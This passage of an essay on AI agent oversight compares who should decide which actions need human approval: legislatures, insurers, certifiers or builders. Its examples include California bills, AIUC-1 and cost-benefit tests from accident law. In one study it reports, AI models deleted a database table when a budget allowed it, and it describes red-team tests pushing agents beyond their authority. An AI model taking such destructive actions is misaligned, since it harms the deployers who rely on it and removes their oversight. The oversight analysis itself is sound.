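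The bill had an exception for such cases. If prior approval was "substantially disruptive" to the system's operation, the agency would review the system's actions periodically instead, while real-time monitoring continued. An earlier version, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 833*, had exempted only existing systems that would become unstable if they had to pause for a human. The Assembly committee defended the broader exception, saying it let agencies suit oversight to their circumstances.

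The agency's own "oversight personnel" would have decided whether the exception applied, without needing any outside body to agree. They could be a single employee whom the agency had picked and the state had trained. The agency would have sent the state's technology department a summary of an annual assessment, but the version before the committee kept that summary out of public records. A survey by the technology department gave some reason to doubt this kind of self-assessment. It asked 204 state bodies whether they used high-risk automated decision systems, and all 198 that answered said no. The committee found that hard to reconcile with the AI it could see agencies using.

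The test was also odd because it measured disruption to the AI system, not the harm a wrong action could do. Opening a dam's floodgate is rare and dangerous, and a human could approve it without much delay. Exempting traffic signals is sensible, but a system that could cut power to a city in under a second would qualify for the same reason. A better rule for that system might limit what it can do, since neither approval beforehand nor a review the next month would help.

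SB 833 passed the Senate 37–0 but stalled in the Assembly in 2025, and a committee held it again on 13 August 2026. The legislative session closed on 31 August, according to Paubox's *California bill would bar AI from replacing licensed clinical judgment* (2026), and the bill lapsed. The approval rule may not have been the reason it failed. Industry had objected mainly to a duty to report incidents, which the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, had agreed to remove a year earlier. In February 2026 he had introduced another bill, SB 1011, to require human oversight of AI in electricity and gas networks. *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) described it as putting humans in the loop for high-risk decisions, which is narrower than requiring approval for every action.

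### Slow rules and crude categories

Critics of regulation say it can't keep up. Duane Morris' *Robo Boss Rejection* (2025) dates the first No Robo Bosses bill to December 2024, so California will have taken 31 months to get from a proposal to a rule in force. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and Article 14 will start to apply more than six and a half years later. By comparison, Anthropic took five months to turn auto mode from an experiment into a default.

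How quickly a rule goes out of date depends on what it describes. A ban on firing people based only on a machine's output doesn't need rewriting whenever a builder releases a new model, and EU law has contained a version of Article 22 since 1995. Rules that describe the technology go out of date sooner. SB 947 applies to software that issues "simplified output, including a score, classification, or recommendation". That definition fits a tool that ranks warehouse workers, but it's less clear that it fits an agent that reads a month of someone's messages and drafts the dismissal letter. Legislatures can leave such definitions to an agency that can revise them more quickly, but this moves the decision further from voters.

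Regulators' slowness is more serious in an emergency, when a builder can withdraw a faulty product the same day. Supporters of regulation can accept this, because a legal minimum still lets a builder be stricter. But a legal minimum can't make a careless builder react in time unless an agency already has the power to order a product off the market, as regulators of cars and medical devices do.

Critics also complain that legal categories are crude. A business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued in June that SB 947 would regulate "even low-risk applications". The California Hospital Association said an early version of AB 1979 would affect "virtually every health care interaction", including the alerts and summaries already built into patient records. Both had a point, because a law that treats spell-checking a patient's notes like making a diagnosis wastes doctors'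 time, and they may then review diagnoses less carefully.

Legislators responded by narrowing both bills, but this created a different problem. SB 947 now has no specific rules for software that decides whom to hire, and it doesn't protect contractors. A delivery driver who works as a contractor can lose her income when a platform closes her account automatically, while a salaried clerk gets a human check before a written warning, if a court counts the warning as discipline. Uber and Lyft were among the bill's opponents in June, when it still covered account closures. A category can be crude because it includes too much or because it leaves out people with little influence, and lobbying mostly corrects the first error. Article 14's sliding standard avoids some of this crudeness within its list of uses, but the list itself still includes some uses and excludes others, as the refund agent shows.

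### A person who can't judge

A rule that requires a human in the process may achieve nothing if that person lacks the time, knowledge or authority to disagree with the AI. Mia Bonta, AB 1979's author, conceded that a human in the loop is "not a panacea". The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) quotes her citing a 2023 study in which clinicians' accuracy fell from 73% to 62% when they had help from a biased model.

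SB 947 is open to this objection because it requires only "a human", with no rules on training, time or independence from the manager who wants the employee gone. If an employer gives one reviewer 200 flags in an eight-hour day, the reviewer has 2.4 minutes for each. The AI Act's written requirements are stronger. Deployers must choose people with the competence and authority for the job, and the system's design must help those people stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when there are signs that it is wrong.

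Regulators could also check whether a human reviewer is exercising judgement instead of whether one is present. Suppose a system is wrong in 5% of cases and a reviewer sees 2,000 cases. About 100 should be wrong, so a reviewer who never disagrees is almost certainly not reviewing them. An inspector could spot this from the employer's records without knowing anything about AI, but SB 947 doesn't require employers to keep such records.

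An ineffective reviewer can make things worse by taking the blame. If a hospital's software recommends the wrong dose and a nurse fails to override it, the hospital and the builder can both blame her. The California Legislature's analysis of another bill, AB 2575, describes an early version that would have barred those who develop, modify or use AI from using that defense. Such a rule would give them a reason to make the human check work, because they could no longer gain by blaming the reviewer.

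SB 947 relies mainly on penalties to create that incentive. A violation carries a civil penalty of $500. If a proper review takes a manager two hours at $60 an hour, it costs $120. Counting only the penalty, an employer who expects to be caught less than 24% of the time saves money by skipping the review. Punitive damages and legal fees could make a lawsuit far more expensive, but only the state's Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor can enforce the Act under its own provisions. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that an earlier draft let workers sue for damages themselves. Legislators removed that provision. How carefully Californian employers review their systems' decisions will therefore depend a good deal on how many inspectors the state pays for.

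## The case for letting insurance underwriters decide

The main argument for letting underwriters decide which AI actions need a human is that insurers save money when they prevent losses. An insurer that inspects its customers pays fewer claims, whereas a state pays for labour inspectors out of taxes and gets none of the money back when they prevent an unfair dismissal. If the furniture shop's insurer allows the agent to do too much alone, the insurer pays for the mistakes, up to the policy limit. If it insists on a human for every $40 refund, the shop can buy cover from a less strict insurer.

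Builders often pay little when a default turns out to be too loose. According to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. Other model providers offer comparable terms, though several protect customers more fully against copyright claims. If the shop's software firm had the same limit and charged $12,000 a year, it would owe at most $12,000 for $400,000 of mistaken refunds. An insurer covering those refunds could owe most of the rest.

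An insurer also sees losses at many firms, whichever builder's agent they use. Suppose it covers 2,000 shops, half of which require an employee to approve refunds above $500 and half above $1,000. If claims average $3,000 a year per shop in the first group and $4,000 in the second, the insurer can estimate that the looser rule costs roughly $1,000 a year per shop. The estimate is rough because careful shops may prefer the lower threshold and make fewer mistakes anyway. A builder can count errors in its own product much sooner, but it may never learn what they cost.

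Most business policies come up for renewal every year, so an underwriter can change the terms far faster than California wrote its law on dismissals, though not as fast as Anthropic changes a default. An underwriter can also set different terms for different customers, with a specificity that a legislature would struggle to write into a rule. A shop with two years of clean records might get a $1,000 threshold, while an antiques dealer whose agent often misjudges damage keeps the $500 one.

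### How an underwriter moves the boundary

An underwriter's bluntest option is to refuse cover, for instance to any shop whose agent signs supplier contracts without a human. The shop might carry on uninsured, but CSIS points out that businesses routinely refuse to work with suppliers who can't prove they have the relevant cover.

CSIS gives an example from shipping of how powerful this can be. Nearly all major oil terminals require tankers to carry liability insurance. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut off that insurance for most of the world's tankers if they carried Iranian crude, and Iran's oil exports plummeted. Governments applied the pressure in that case, and it worked because the terminals already required proof of insurance. An underwriter will have much less power over the furniture shop until the shop's landlord, its bank or the law requires a policy that covers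 the AI agent.

When premiums reflect risk, a business can choose whether a human must approve an AI agent's actions. Suppose an insurer charges a shop $15,000 a year if an employee approves refunds above $500, and $21,000 if the agent issues them alone. The shop makes 100 such refunds a month. At $2 a check, approval costs $2,400 a year and saves $6,000 in premiums, so the shop keeps it. A shop with the same premiums and number of refunds, but checks that cost $8 each, would spend $9,600 a year on approval. It would do better to pay the higher premium and let the agent decide. If $6,000 is a fair estimate of the extra claims, both shops have chosen sensibly without anyone imposing the same rule on both.

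A condition of cover is stricter, and it can name the action that needs a human. The underwriter can require an employee to approve every deletion of customer records, and may refuse a claim if nobody did. The shop might not think about that condition until it has a loss, so the underwriter could also require the shop to enforce the rule in its central software settings.

A sublimit is a lower maximum payout for one kind of loss. An insurer might pay up to $1 million overall, but only $50,000 for any one mistake that no human approved. The sublimit wouldn't affect a $5,000 refund. But if deleting the customer database could cost $600,000, the shop would bear $550,000 of the loss unless an employee had approved the deletion. Few owners would let the agent make that decision alone. CSIS reports that, in practice, insurers have mostly used sublimits to reduce their exposure to AI under existing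 policies.

Underwriters can also inspect a firm before they insure it or while the policy runs. CSIS reports that underwriters at the insurer Beazley now ask structured questions about AI governance as a condition of cover. Firms can answer such questions dishonestly, but logs are harder to fake. If the shop's log shows that one employee approved 180 refunds in 15 minutes, she spent an average of five seconds on each. The underwriter can treat those refunds as automated and charge accordingly.

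Inspecting every small shop would cost more than many of the policies bring in, so an insurer may rely on certification instead. An outside auditor checks the agent against a published standard, and a firm whose agent passes gets a discount or qualifies for cover. If the standard requires a human to approve bank transfers, every firm that wants the discount has to add that step. Much of the underwriter's power then passes to whoever writes the standard, as it would with the autonomy certificates that Feng and colleagues propose.

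### Fire codes and crash tests

Insurers have shaped safety rules in this way before. In 1896, fire insurance underwriters founded the National Fire Protection Association, a private body that still writes many of the model codes for fire safety in American buildings. CSIS explains that these codes have no legal force until a state or local government adopts them, which almost all do. Insurers then grade how rigorously each community enforces its code and set their prices to match, so property owners can expect to pay more in a town that neglects its inspections.

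An AI version might begin with a model code, drafted by insurance underwriters, that forbids agents to delete customer records without human approval. Elected state legislators would decide whether to make it law, and insurers could charge more in states that enforced it badly.

Massachusetts made liability insurance compulsory for drivers in 1927, and every other state except New Hampshire eventually followed. Car insurers paid for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which dates from 1959 and publishes crash-test ratings. CSIS credits these ratings with decades of influence on how carmakers design for safety. A bad rating doesn't ban a car, but carmakers would rather not sell cars that buyers know protect people poorly. A similar institute for AI could run the same set of refund requests through every customer-service agent and publish how often each agent exceeded its authority.

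Governments helped in both cases, by turning the fire codes into law and by requiring drivers to buy insurance. The things insurers tested also changed more slowly than an AI agent can. A brick wall resists fire as well in its tenth year as in its first, and a carmaker sells roughly the same design for several years, but the builder of the shop's agent could replace the agent's model a month after the test.

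### What insurers sell now

Specialist insurers sell most of the cover written specifically for AI, while many large insurers are getting permission to exclude AI from their standard policies. Munich Re, a German company that mainly insures other insurers, has sold a product called aiSure since 2018. According to CSIS, the underwriter and the customer agree on a target for an AI system, such as a maximum error rate, and the policy pays if the system does worse. In one case Munich Re evaluated a mortgage-screening tool itself and then insured its performance.

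Armilla AI sells policies on behalf of Chaucer and Axis Capital, which operate in the Lloyd's of London insurance market. Its policies cover AI systems that underperform, invent facts or break regulations, up to $25 million per customer. Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), based in San Francisco, offers up to $50 million, and its named policyholders include the voice-AI company ElevenLabs.

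Insurance against an AI agent's poor performance could lead to fewer human approvals unless the contract also requires review. Suppose the shop insures itself against an error rate above 1% on large refunds. The underwriter then has a reason to test the agent carefully, but the shop has less reason to pay an employee to catch the agent's mistakes, because the insurer will bear part of the cost.

AIUC has gone furthest towards a common standard with AIUC-1, its set of requirements for the security and reliability of AI agents. In July 2026 it described the standard to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* explains that accredited outside auditors check a company's controls and AIUC runs its own technical tests. AIUC then reviews the results and issues the certificate.

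AIUC-1 requires companies to have safeguards that stop an agent from taking unauthorised actions or making decisions beyond its intended scope, and outside experts must test the agent's use of tools at least every three months. Human approval for sensitive actions, however, is a supplemental control, which a company may leave out. Providing ways for people to intervene in real time is also optional.

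The standard's requirement to flag high-risk outputs for human review is also optional. myctrl.tools' *Flag high risk outputs*, an unofficial copy of that part of the standard, shows that a company that selects the requirement writes its own definition of high risk and should install software to detect such outputs. A documented process for people to review them is only supplemental.

One of AIUC's examples, in which an agent attempts an unauthorised refund, resembles the furniture shop's problem. The company shows the auditor which tools the agent may use, any limits on the number or size of its transactions, and the records of what it did. It shows evidence of human approval only if it selected that control. A tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority. AIUC says the institution using the agent, not the assessor, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A shop could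 presumably let its agent refund up to $500 or $5,000 without approval and pass either way, provided it could justify the limit and the agent respected it.

AIUC therefore checks the boundary but leaves the deployer most of the power to set it. However, it suggested to the Financial Stability Board that financial institutions should treat a change in an approval threshold as a material change and then reassess the affected controls. That would make it harder to pass an audit with a $500 threshold and raise it to $5,000 the following week.

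AIUC acknowledges in its filing that it has a commercial interest in outside certification, and warns that relying on a few certifiers could become "a source of correlated false confidence." It has a reason to pass companies it hopes to insure. How much the prospect of paying their claims offsets this depends on the share of losses it would bear itself.

Neither CSIS's account of the market nor AIUC's filing describes a policy that requires a human to approve named actions. A private contract may include such a condition, but the $500 rule in the furniture shop's imaginary policy isn't evidence of what insurers typically sell.

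### Pricing each action

A yearly policy is a crude way to decide whether the shop's agent may issue a particular refund. In *Insuring Every Action* (2026), Hao-Hsuan Chen, who works on risk management and insurance at National Chengchi University in Taiwan, proposes a system that would decide such cases one at a time, using rules and a budget fixed in a contract. The system sits between the agent and the shop's software, so the agent can propose an action but can't carry it out directly.

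The system first assigns each proposed action to one of seven classes, based on what the action does rather than the tool's name. Each class has a fixed safe substitute.

| Class | Example from the shop | Safe substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | Look up an order | None needed; the action runs |
| Adding data | Save a note on a customer's file | None needed; the action runs |
| Money, up to the cap | Refund $40 | None needed; the action runs |
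| Changing data | Correct a delivery address | Work out the change and record it without making it |
| Destroying data | Permanently delete a customer's records | Log the proposed deletion |
| Money, above the cap | Refund $5,000 | Draft the refund for a human to approve |
| Commitment to an outsider | Sign a contract with a haulage firm | Pass the request to a human and pause |

Actions in the first three classes need no reserve. For the other four, the system calculates a reserve, which is a cautious estimate of how much more the action could cost than its substitute. The agent has a budget for reserves. If the remaining budget covers an action's reserve, the system subtracts the reserve and the action goes ahead without a human. Otherwise the system uses the substitute.

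Suppose the contract sets a cap of $50 and gives the agent a budget of 1,000 units. In one of Chen's examples, a $500 refund needs a reserve of 675 units. The first such refund goes out automatically, even though it is above the cap, and leaves 325 units. That isn't enough for a second $500 refund, so an employee has to approve it, though it may be just as deserving as the first.

The system doesn't give back the reserve when a refund turns out to be correct, so even a perfect agent eventually has to ask a human. Chen accepts this in exchange for a strong guarantee. Suppose the contract allows a 5% chance that losses exceed reserves at any point in 100 actions. If that chance is split equally, each action's reserve can have at most a 0.05% chance of being too small. The chance that at least one falls short is then at most 100 × 0.05%, or 5%. The arithmetic is correct, but the guarantee depends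 on accurate reserves for individual actions, and Chen leaves a full test of that assumption to a later version.

If the contract raises the cap from $50 to $500, both $500 refunds go out automatically and use none of the budget. If the cap stays at $50 but the budget is zero, an employee has to approve both. Whoever chooses these two numbers in the contract therefore decides which refunds need a human. If the shop chooses them instead of the underwriter, the system only enforces the shop's own rule, however sophisticated the pricing is.

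Chen guards against quiet changes by stating the cap openly in the contract and not letting it rise with the budget, so a shop with plenty of reserve can't have its large refunds reclassified as small ones. This doesn't help anyone choose the right cap, and Chen hasn't yet tested how much the cap affects the results.

The choice of classes also affects what people see. In a live test, three AI models worked on a real database under a version of the contract that sends blocked deletions to a human. When the task encouraged them to delete a whole table, they averaged between 1.8 and 3.0 requests for a human per run. They triggered none when the task was to clear out old rows, because the contract treated those changes as reversible and recorded them without sending them to a human.

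Chen tried the design in four environments. One replayed 360 sequences of actions that AI models had proposed for a database, and another simulated five customer-service cases. The other two used published records of an AI agent handling 30 retail and 30 airline conversations. Chen measured how much reserve the system needed before it released half of the agent's authority, which is roughly the share of its actions that run as proposed, with riskier ones usually counting for more. The simulated refunds needed 289 units, the retail records 576, the airline records 1,014 and the database 6,457. The last figure is about 22 times the first. (A passage elsewhere in the paper puts the database figure above 8,000, which would make the gap wider still.)

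Chen attributes this order to how hard each environment's worst actions are to reverse. That seems plausible, since a deleted table may be gone for good, while a shop can sometimes recover a refund. Four environments with partly invented losses can't establish a general rule, but they suggest that an underwriter who charged the same price for every "AI agent" would badly overcharge some customers and undercharge others.

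The refund simulation gives the best evidence for pricing actions one by one. Chen counted both wrongly paid and wrongly refused refunds as losses, because otherwise a system that blocked everything would score best. The average loss was $302 with no controls. A fixed cap released 75% of the agent's authority, and the average loss was $287. A budget of 700 units released 77% and reduced the average loss to $147. If this held with real customers, a shop could give its agent about as much freedom as under the fixed cap, with about half the loss. But the result comes from five imaginary cases, so insurers shouldn't use it to set premiums.

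The live test also suggests that an underwriter should ask which model a customer uses. When the budget was large enough to permit the damaging deletion, two OpenAI models carried it out in all five runs, while DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in two of five. Five runs are too few to rank the models, but the same contract could lead to different claims depending on the model.

*Insuring Every Action* is one researcher's design and is not available as a product. Chen lists a trial on a working commercial platform as future work. The design also charges nothing for looking up an order, even if the agent opens the wrong one and reveals another customer's address. It records such reads against a separate budget, but Chen leaves the pricing of privacy for later, so the leak would not affect the shop's reserve.

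### Answerable to a loss ratio

That customer might also ask why an insurance company should decide how well a shop protects her. CSIS takes this objection seriously even though it favours a large role for insurers. Underwriters don't answer to voters, and they don't have to consider the public interest, only their own loss ratios, the share of premiums they pay out in claims. State insurance regulators check that insurers can pay those claims and treat policyholders fairly, but they don't generally tell insurers which risks to cover. A few managers of insurance capital could end up deciding what thousands of businesses may automate.

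CSIS replies that the realistic alternative is often no rule at all. Congress debated cybersecurity from the mid-1990s into the 2020s and passed laws for particular sectors, such as health care and finance. Meanwhile, CSIS argues, cyber insurers' requirements determined security practices at most companies, because only insurers kept up with the technology.

The same paper weakens this reply. In it, CSIS accepts much of a 2025 study by the legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and enforced their security requirements inconsistently. CSIS concludes that those insurers "priced risk without disciplining it" and wants governments to build better systems for checking AI before that happens again. An insurer that demands human approval can lose customers to one that doesn't, even when the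 approval is worth having. The reply is still a good answer to anyone who would wait for Congress, but California has shown that a legislature can act on some AI decisions in under three years.

A harder problem for the insurers' case is that an underwriter counts only the losses that somebody can make the shop pay for. The check on disclosures from the earlier example costs $20,000 a year, saves the shop $5,000 and spares 500 customers $100 each. If ten of those customers claim compensation, the insurer pays $1,000, so it has no reason to offer a discount of more than about $1,000 for the check. The shop therefore still skips the check, and customers bear the other $49,000 of harm even though the insurer has measured its own risk correctly.

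A legislature could change this without deciding which actions need a human. If it required the shop to pay $100 automatically to everyone whose address its agent disclosed, the insurer would expect $50,000 a year in claims. The insurer would then have a strong reason to insist on the $20,000 check or something cheaper that worked as well.

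## The case for changing who decides as risk rises

An automatic $100 payment for every leaked address would split the decision between the legislature, which would set what a leak costs the shop, and the insurer, which would work out whether a human check was the cheapest way to avoid that cost. Some people would divide every decision about AI agents similarly. Builders and their users would decide when the possible loss is small, insurers when it is larger, and regulators when the harm is one that nobody could pay for or that violates someone's rights.

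The reasoning comes mainly from the economics of accident law, and most of it is decades older than AI agents.

### When a check is worth its cost

In January 1944 a barge called the *Anna C* broke loose in New York harbour, struck a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. The barge's attendant had gone ashore the previous afternoon. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board. He compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). An owner who skips a precaution is careless if B < P × L. The harbour was crowded and ships were constantly moving, so Hand concluded that the owner should have had an attendant aboard during daylight working hours. He left open whether the barge needed one at night.

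American courts often use this formula to decide whether someone was negligent. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* applies it to people who supervise AI systems. When a precaution works only some of the time, the comparison should count only the harm the precaution prevents.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a review costs $2, the furniture shop's agent makes an error once in 1,000 actions, and the reviewer catches half of the errors. Each review then has a 1-in-2,000 chance of preventing a loss, so it pays when the possible loss is more than $4,000. The shop should have someone review a $5,000 refund, where the check is worth $2.50, and let the agent issue a $40 refund, where it is worth 2 cents.

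The threshold changes a lot with the agent's error rate and the share of errors the reviewer catches. If the reviewer catches only a tenth of the errors, review doesn't pay until the possible loss exceeds $20,000. If the agent makes an error once in 100 actions and the reviewer catches half, review pays once the possible loss exceeds $400.

### Who should weigh the costs

Hand's formula can show whether a precaution was worth taking, but not who should take it. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), Guido Calabresi, then a law professor at Yale, argued that the cost of an accident should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost.

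Htin uses this idea to argue that developers should make their models easier to supervise. A developer can do that work once, while every business that uses an opaque model has to pay for extra oversight. If the furniture shop's software firm could block duplicate refunds for $50,000, and 1,000 shops would otherwise each spend $2,000 a year looking for them, the firm is the cheapest cost avoider. But an antiques dealer can judge a photograph of a damaged chair more cheaply than the software firm can, so the dealer should handle refunds for damage.

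In 1972 Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff restated the test in a form closer to the dispute over AI agents. They asked which party is in the best position to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and then to act on the result. A court using their test picks the party most likely to calculate the right refund threshold and makes that party pay for accidents, so the court doesn't have to calculate the threshold itself. The best party may be different for refunds and power stations, which is the basic argument against giving every decision to the same party.

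In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared two ways of controlling risk. Under liability, a firm chooses its own precautions and pays for the harm it causes, while under regulation the state imposes precautions in advance. Shavell argued that the better system depends on whether the firm or the state knows more about the risk, whether the firm can pay for the harm, whether it is likely to escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

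A firm that knows more than the state about a risk, and about the cost of reducing it, will usually choose better precautions. This favours letting the shop set its own refund threshold. The state may know more when understanding the danger takes expensive research, or when the evidence is secret, as it may be for attacks on a power grid.

Liability does less to deter a firm that can't pay for all the harm it might cause. A company with $1 million can lose no more than that, whether its agent causes $1 million of harm or $1 billion. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof". Liability also fails when a firm is likely to escape a lawsuit, perhaps because each victim loses too little to sue, the harm appears years later, or nobody can prove who caused it.

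Liability is usually cheaper to administer than inspection, because courts get involved only after harm occurs, while inspectors have to visit careful firms too. Inspecting 10,000 shops at $500 each would cost $5 million a year, which would be a waste if mistaken refunds by the shops' AI agents cost $2 million.

Shavell concluded that society should generally use both systems, with the balance depending on these four considerations. He looked for the lowest total cost, so his analysis doesn't give independent weight to rights, such as an employee's right to be heard before she loses her job.

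### What a firm leaves out

If the shop would bear only 10% of any loss, the $2 review is worth a tenth as much to the shop, which won't pay for it until the possible loss exceeds $40,000. The shop therefore skips worthwhile reviews when the possible loss is between $4,000 and $40,000.

Insurance would help if the shop bears so little of the loss because it can't pay, but not if the reason is that few victims make claims. If the shop has $100,000 and its agent could cause a $1 million loss, a policy for the full $1 million gives the insurer a reason to demand the review. But if the shop bears 10% because nine in ten victims never make a claim, the insurer also expects to pay only 10%, so like the shop, it won't demand the review below $40,000.

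As an example of the largest losses, imagine an agent that helps run an electricity network. Each of its actions has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a $5 billion loss, and a reviewer would again catch half of the errors. The expected loss is $5 per action, so the review is worth $2.50 to society and costs $2. The company's assets and insurance total $50 million, so it can't lose more than that, and the review is worth only 2.5 cents to it.

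The benefit to society in this example is only slightly above the cost, and would no longer exceed it if the chance of disaster were one in two billion. More importantly, the review is worth 2.5 cents to the company whether the loss would be $5 billion or $500 billion. For the review to be worth $2 to the company, it would need at least $4 billion at stake in assets or insurance, which is 80 times the largest policy that AIUC offers.

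These results support the three-way division. A builder and its users can decide about the freelance programmer's files or the shop's $40 refunds, because they bear the loss and know the most about it. An insurer has a reason to care about the shop's $600,000 customer database, because losing it could bankrupt the shop but not the insurer. Regulators should decide about the electricity network, because no private party has enough money at stake to choose well. They should also decide about dismissals, because the cost to the employer is a poor measure of what the employee is owed.

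However, the size of the loss can't always settle who should decide. The customer's $100 loss from a leaked address is small, but regulators should handle such cases until the law makes the shop pay for the loss. A company that risks $300,000 of its own design files faces a much larger loss, but outsiders have little reason to interfere.

### Unknown odds, small losses and disputed labels

Nobody knows whether the agent on the electricity network has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a disaster per action. To be 95% confident that the chance is no higher, someone would have to observe about three billion actions without a disaster. If the true chance is one in 100 million, each review is worth $25 to society. A scheme that assigns decisions by risk therefore depends on probabilities that are hardest to estimate for the rare disasters where they matter most.

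Htin argues that the burden in Hand's formula is also hard to determine for AI. A hospital might buy a system because it detects tumours in patterns that no doctor can see. No amount of effort would then let a doctor verify its findings. After an accident, a court may infer from the harm alone that somebody failed to take a precaution. That gives firms little guidance on which actions need a human.

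Htin wants deployers to report serious failures and near-misses to a central database, so that courts and insurers can estimate how likely such failures are. The database could also let regulators require human approval for a new kind of action at first, then hand the decision to insurers or builders as the record grows. Htin points out that tort law, the law of compensation for harm, has often developed this way. Courts first made the users of a new technology pay for all the harm it caused and later, once people understood the risks, only for harm caused by carelessness.

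This cautious approach has a drawback, because almost any action could conceivably lead to disaster. A $40 refund could in theory help to finance a terrorist attack. If a conceivable catastrophe were enough to involve a regulator, the shop would need a permit for everything. Somebody has to decide which dangers are credible, and for rare events the evidence may not show which are.

A second weakness is that small actions can add up. If an employee must approve refunds above $500, the agent can still pay out $5,000 in ten instalments. The shop could add a daily limit on refunds, both per customer and in total. More generally, *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) shows that permission for each step doesn't amount to permission for the sequence, and lists cumulative risk among the things a rule for the whole sequence must cover. An organisation may also let the same person draft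 and approve payments, but not approve a payment they drafted.

A limit in one shop won't catch a fault that affects many shops. If a model update causes 300 mistaken $40 refunds in each of 2,000 shops, the total loss is $24 million, but each shop loses only $12,000 and would correctly treat its refunds as a small risk. The software firm is best placed to notice the pattern, but its contracts may leave nearly all of the loss with the shops. A sensible division of authority would classify actions by the total damage one fault could do, which would give the insurer some say over $40 refunds.

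Finally, somebody has to classify an action's risk before anyone knows who should decide about it. Changing a delivery address looks like a minor edit, but it could send a $6,000 sofa to a thief. Whoever classifies the actions therefore holds much of the power that the scheme was supposed to divide.

Firms also have a reason to choose the lower category. All 198 Californian state bodies that answered the technology department's survey said they had no high-risk automated systems, and AIUC-1 lets a company write its own definition of high risk. The party that benefits from a low classification probably shouldn't have the final say on it. An insurer or regulator could publish the categories, then check a random sample of the actions that firms labelled as low-risk. Checking 200 actions a year takes much less work than approving 200,000, though a sample that small could easily miss a rare but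 dangerous mistake.

### Rules that demand more confidence as severity rises

Armesto and Kolb, of Taller Technologies, propose a rule that varies with severity. Their "delegation envelope" is the set of actions that an organisation has authorised an agent to take alone. An action falls inside it if four things are true: the agent has understood the task, it has relied on acceptable evidence, it is using a permitted method, and it has the authority to act. Since nobody can be certain of all four, the agent may proceed only if the probability that they all hold reaches a threshold, which can never fall as the action becomes more severe.

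In one example, an AI agent has to rebook an employee's trip because a meeting has moved. It can hold a seat without asking if the flight is domestic, in the same cabin and at most $200 more expensive. It has to involve a person if the trip is international, there is a visa risk or the price difference is larger.

Armesto and Kolb don't say how high the threshold should be, but Hand's formula can be used to set it. If a review costs $2 and catches half of the errors, the agent should act alone on an action that could lose $40 only if it is at least 90% likely to be right. For a possible loss of $5,000 the figure is 99.92%, and for $1 million it is 99.9996%. An agent could plausibly show from its record that it meets the 90% standard, but to show that it meets the 99.9996% standard it would need roughly 750,000 actions without an error.

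Whoever sets the threshold and the severity scores decides which actions need a human. Armesto and Kolb leave that choice to the institution's policy, and they acknowledge that an action can be authorised under a bad policy. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. An agent that overestimates its own chance of being right would pass any threshold, so someone else would need to check its estimates.

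They do suggest a useful test of rewording the rules without changing their meaning and measuring how much the set of permitted actions changes. If the shop's agent needs approval to "return a payment" but not to "reverse a charge", the need for approval depends on word choice. An underwriter could run that test before selling a policy.

One of their formal results also shows how several parties could share control. If a revision only tightens existing conditions, and the possible actions stay the same, the set of permitted actions can't grow. Suppose the builder's default lets the agent refund up to $1,000, the insurer lowers the limit to $500, and a law forbids the agent to refuse credit without a human. Each party can add restrictions without asking the others, and the strictest rule applies to each action. The result no longer holds once the builder gives the agent a new tool, so adding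 one should trigger another review.

The drawback is that nobody can loosen a rule that someone else has made too strict. If an overcautious insurer lowers the limit to $20, the shop faces thousands of pointless approvals, and its only remedy is to find another insurer, though that is easier than escaping a law that is too strict.

### Certificates and private regulators

The autonomy certificates proposed by Feng and colleagues would give an outside body part of the job. The developer would store the certified autonomy level with the agent so that other agents could read it. Before accepting a contract signed by the shop's agent, a haulage firm's system could then check whether that agent normally needs a human's approval. That would give some protection to outsiders, who have no influence over the shop's settings.

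To measure an agent's level, Feng and colleagues suggest first having it attempt a set of tasks alone. If it doesn't reach a chosen success rate, a person helps a little more in each round until it does, and the least help it needs determines its level. This test doesn't measure how much harm the agent could do. For example, an agent tested on deleting databases would qualify for level 5 if it did so flawlessly without help. Feng and colleagues also concede that a level 4 agent may be about as risky as a level 5 agent when it needs only a simple approval to take a dangerous action. A law that divided authority by risk would have to combine the certificate with a separate measure of possible harm.

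In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose giving private bodies much more power. The government would set the required outcomes and license private regulators to achieve them. Companies would have to buy regulation from a licensed regulator of their choice. The government would supervise the regulators and could take away the licence of any that failed to deliver the outcomes.

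Suppose a legislature let AI customer-service agents reveal personal data to the wrong person at most once in 100,000 lookups. One private regulator might require an employee to approve every lookup. Another might require software that checks the customer's identity, and charge half as much because it needs fewer inspectors. A furniture shop using such an agent could choose either regulator. Elected politicians would make the value judgement about how much risk customers must accept, and specialists would make the technical judgement about which actions need a human. This separation fits Calabresi and Hirschoff's test well.

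Companies may choose the most lenient regulator, and the government can prevent this only if it can measure the outcome. If the limit were 100 leaked addresses in 10 million lookups a year, a regulator whose customers leaked 500 would clearly have exceeded it. But a regulator that supervised electricity networks badly might go 50 years without a disaster and appear as good as its strictest competitor. Regulatory markets therefore look most promising for frequent, measurable harms to outsiders, and least promising for the rare catastrophes where the case for public control is strongest. Unlike an insurer, a private regulator also doesn't have to pay for the losses it fails to prevent.

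### California's verification laws

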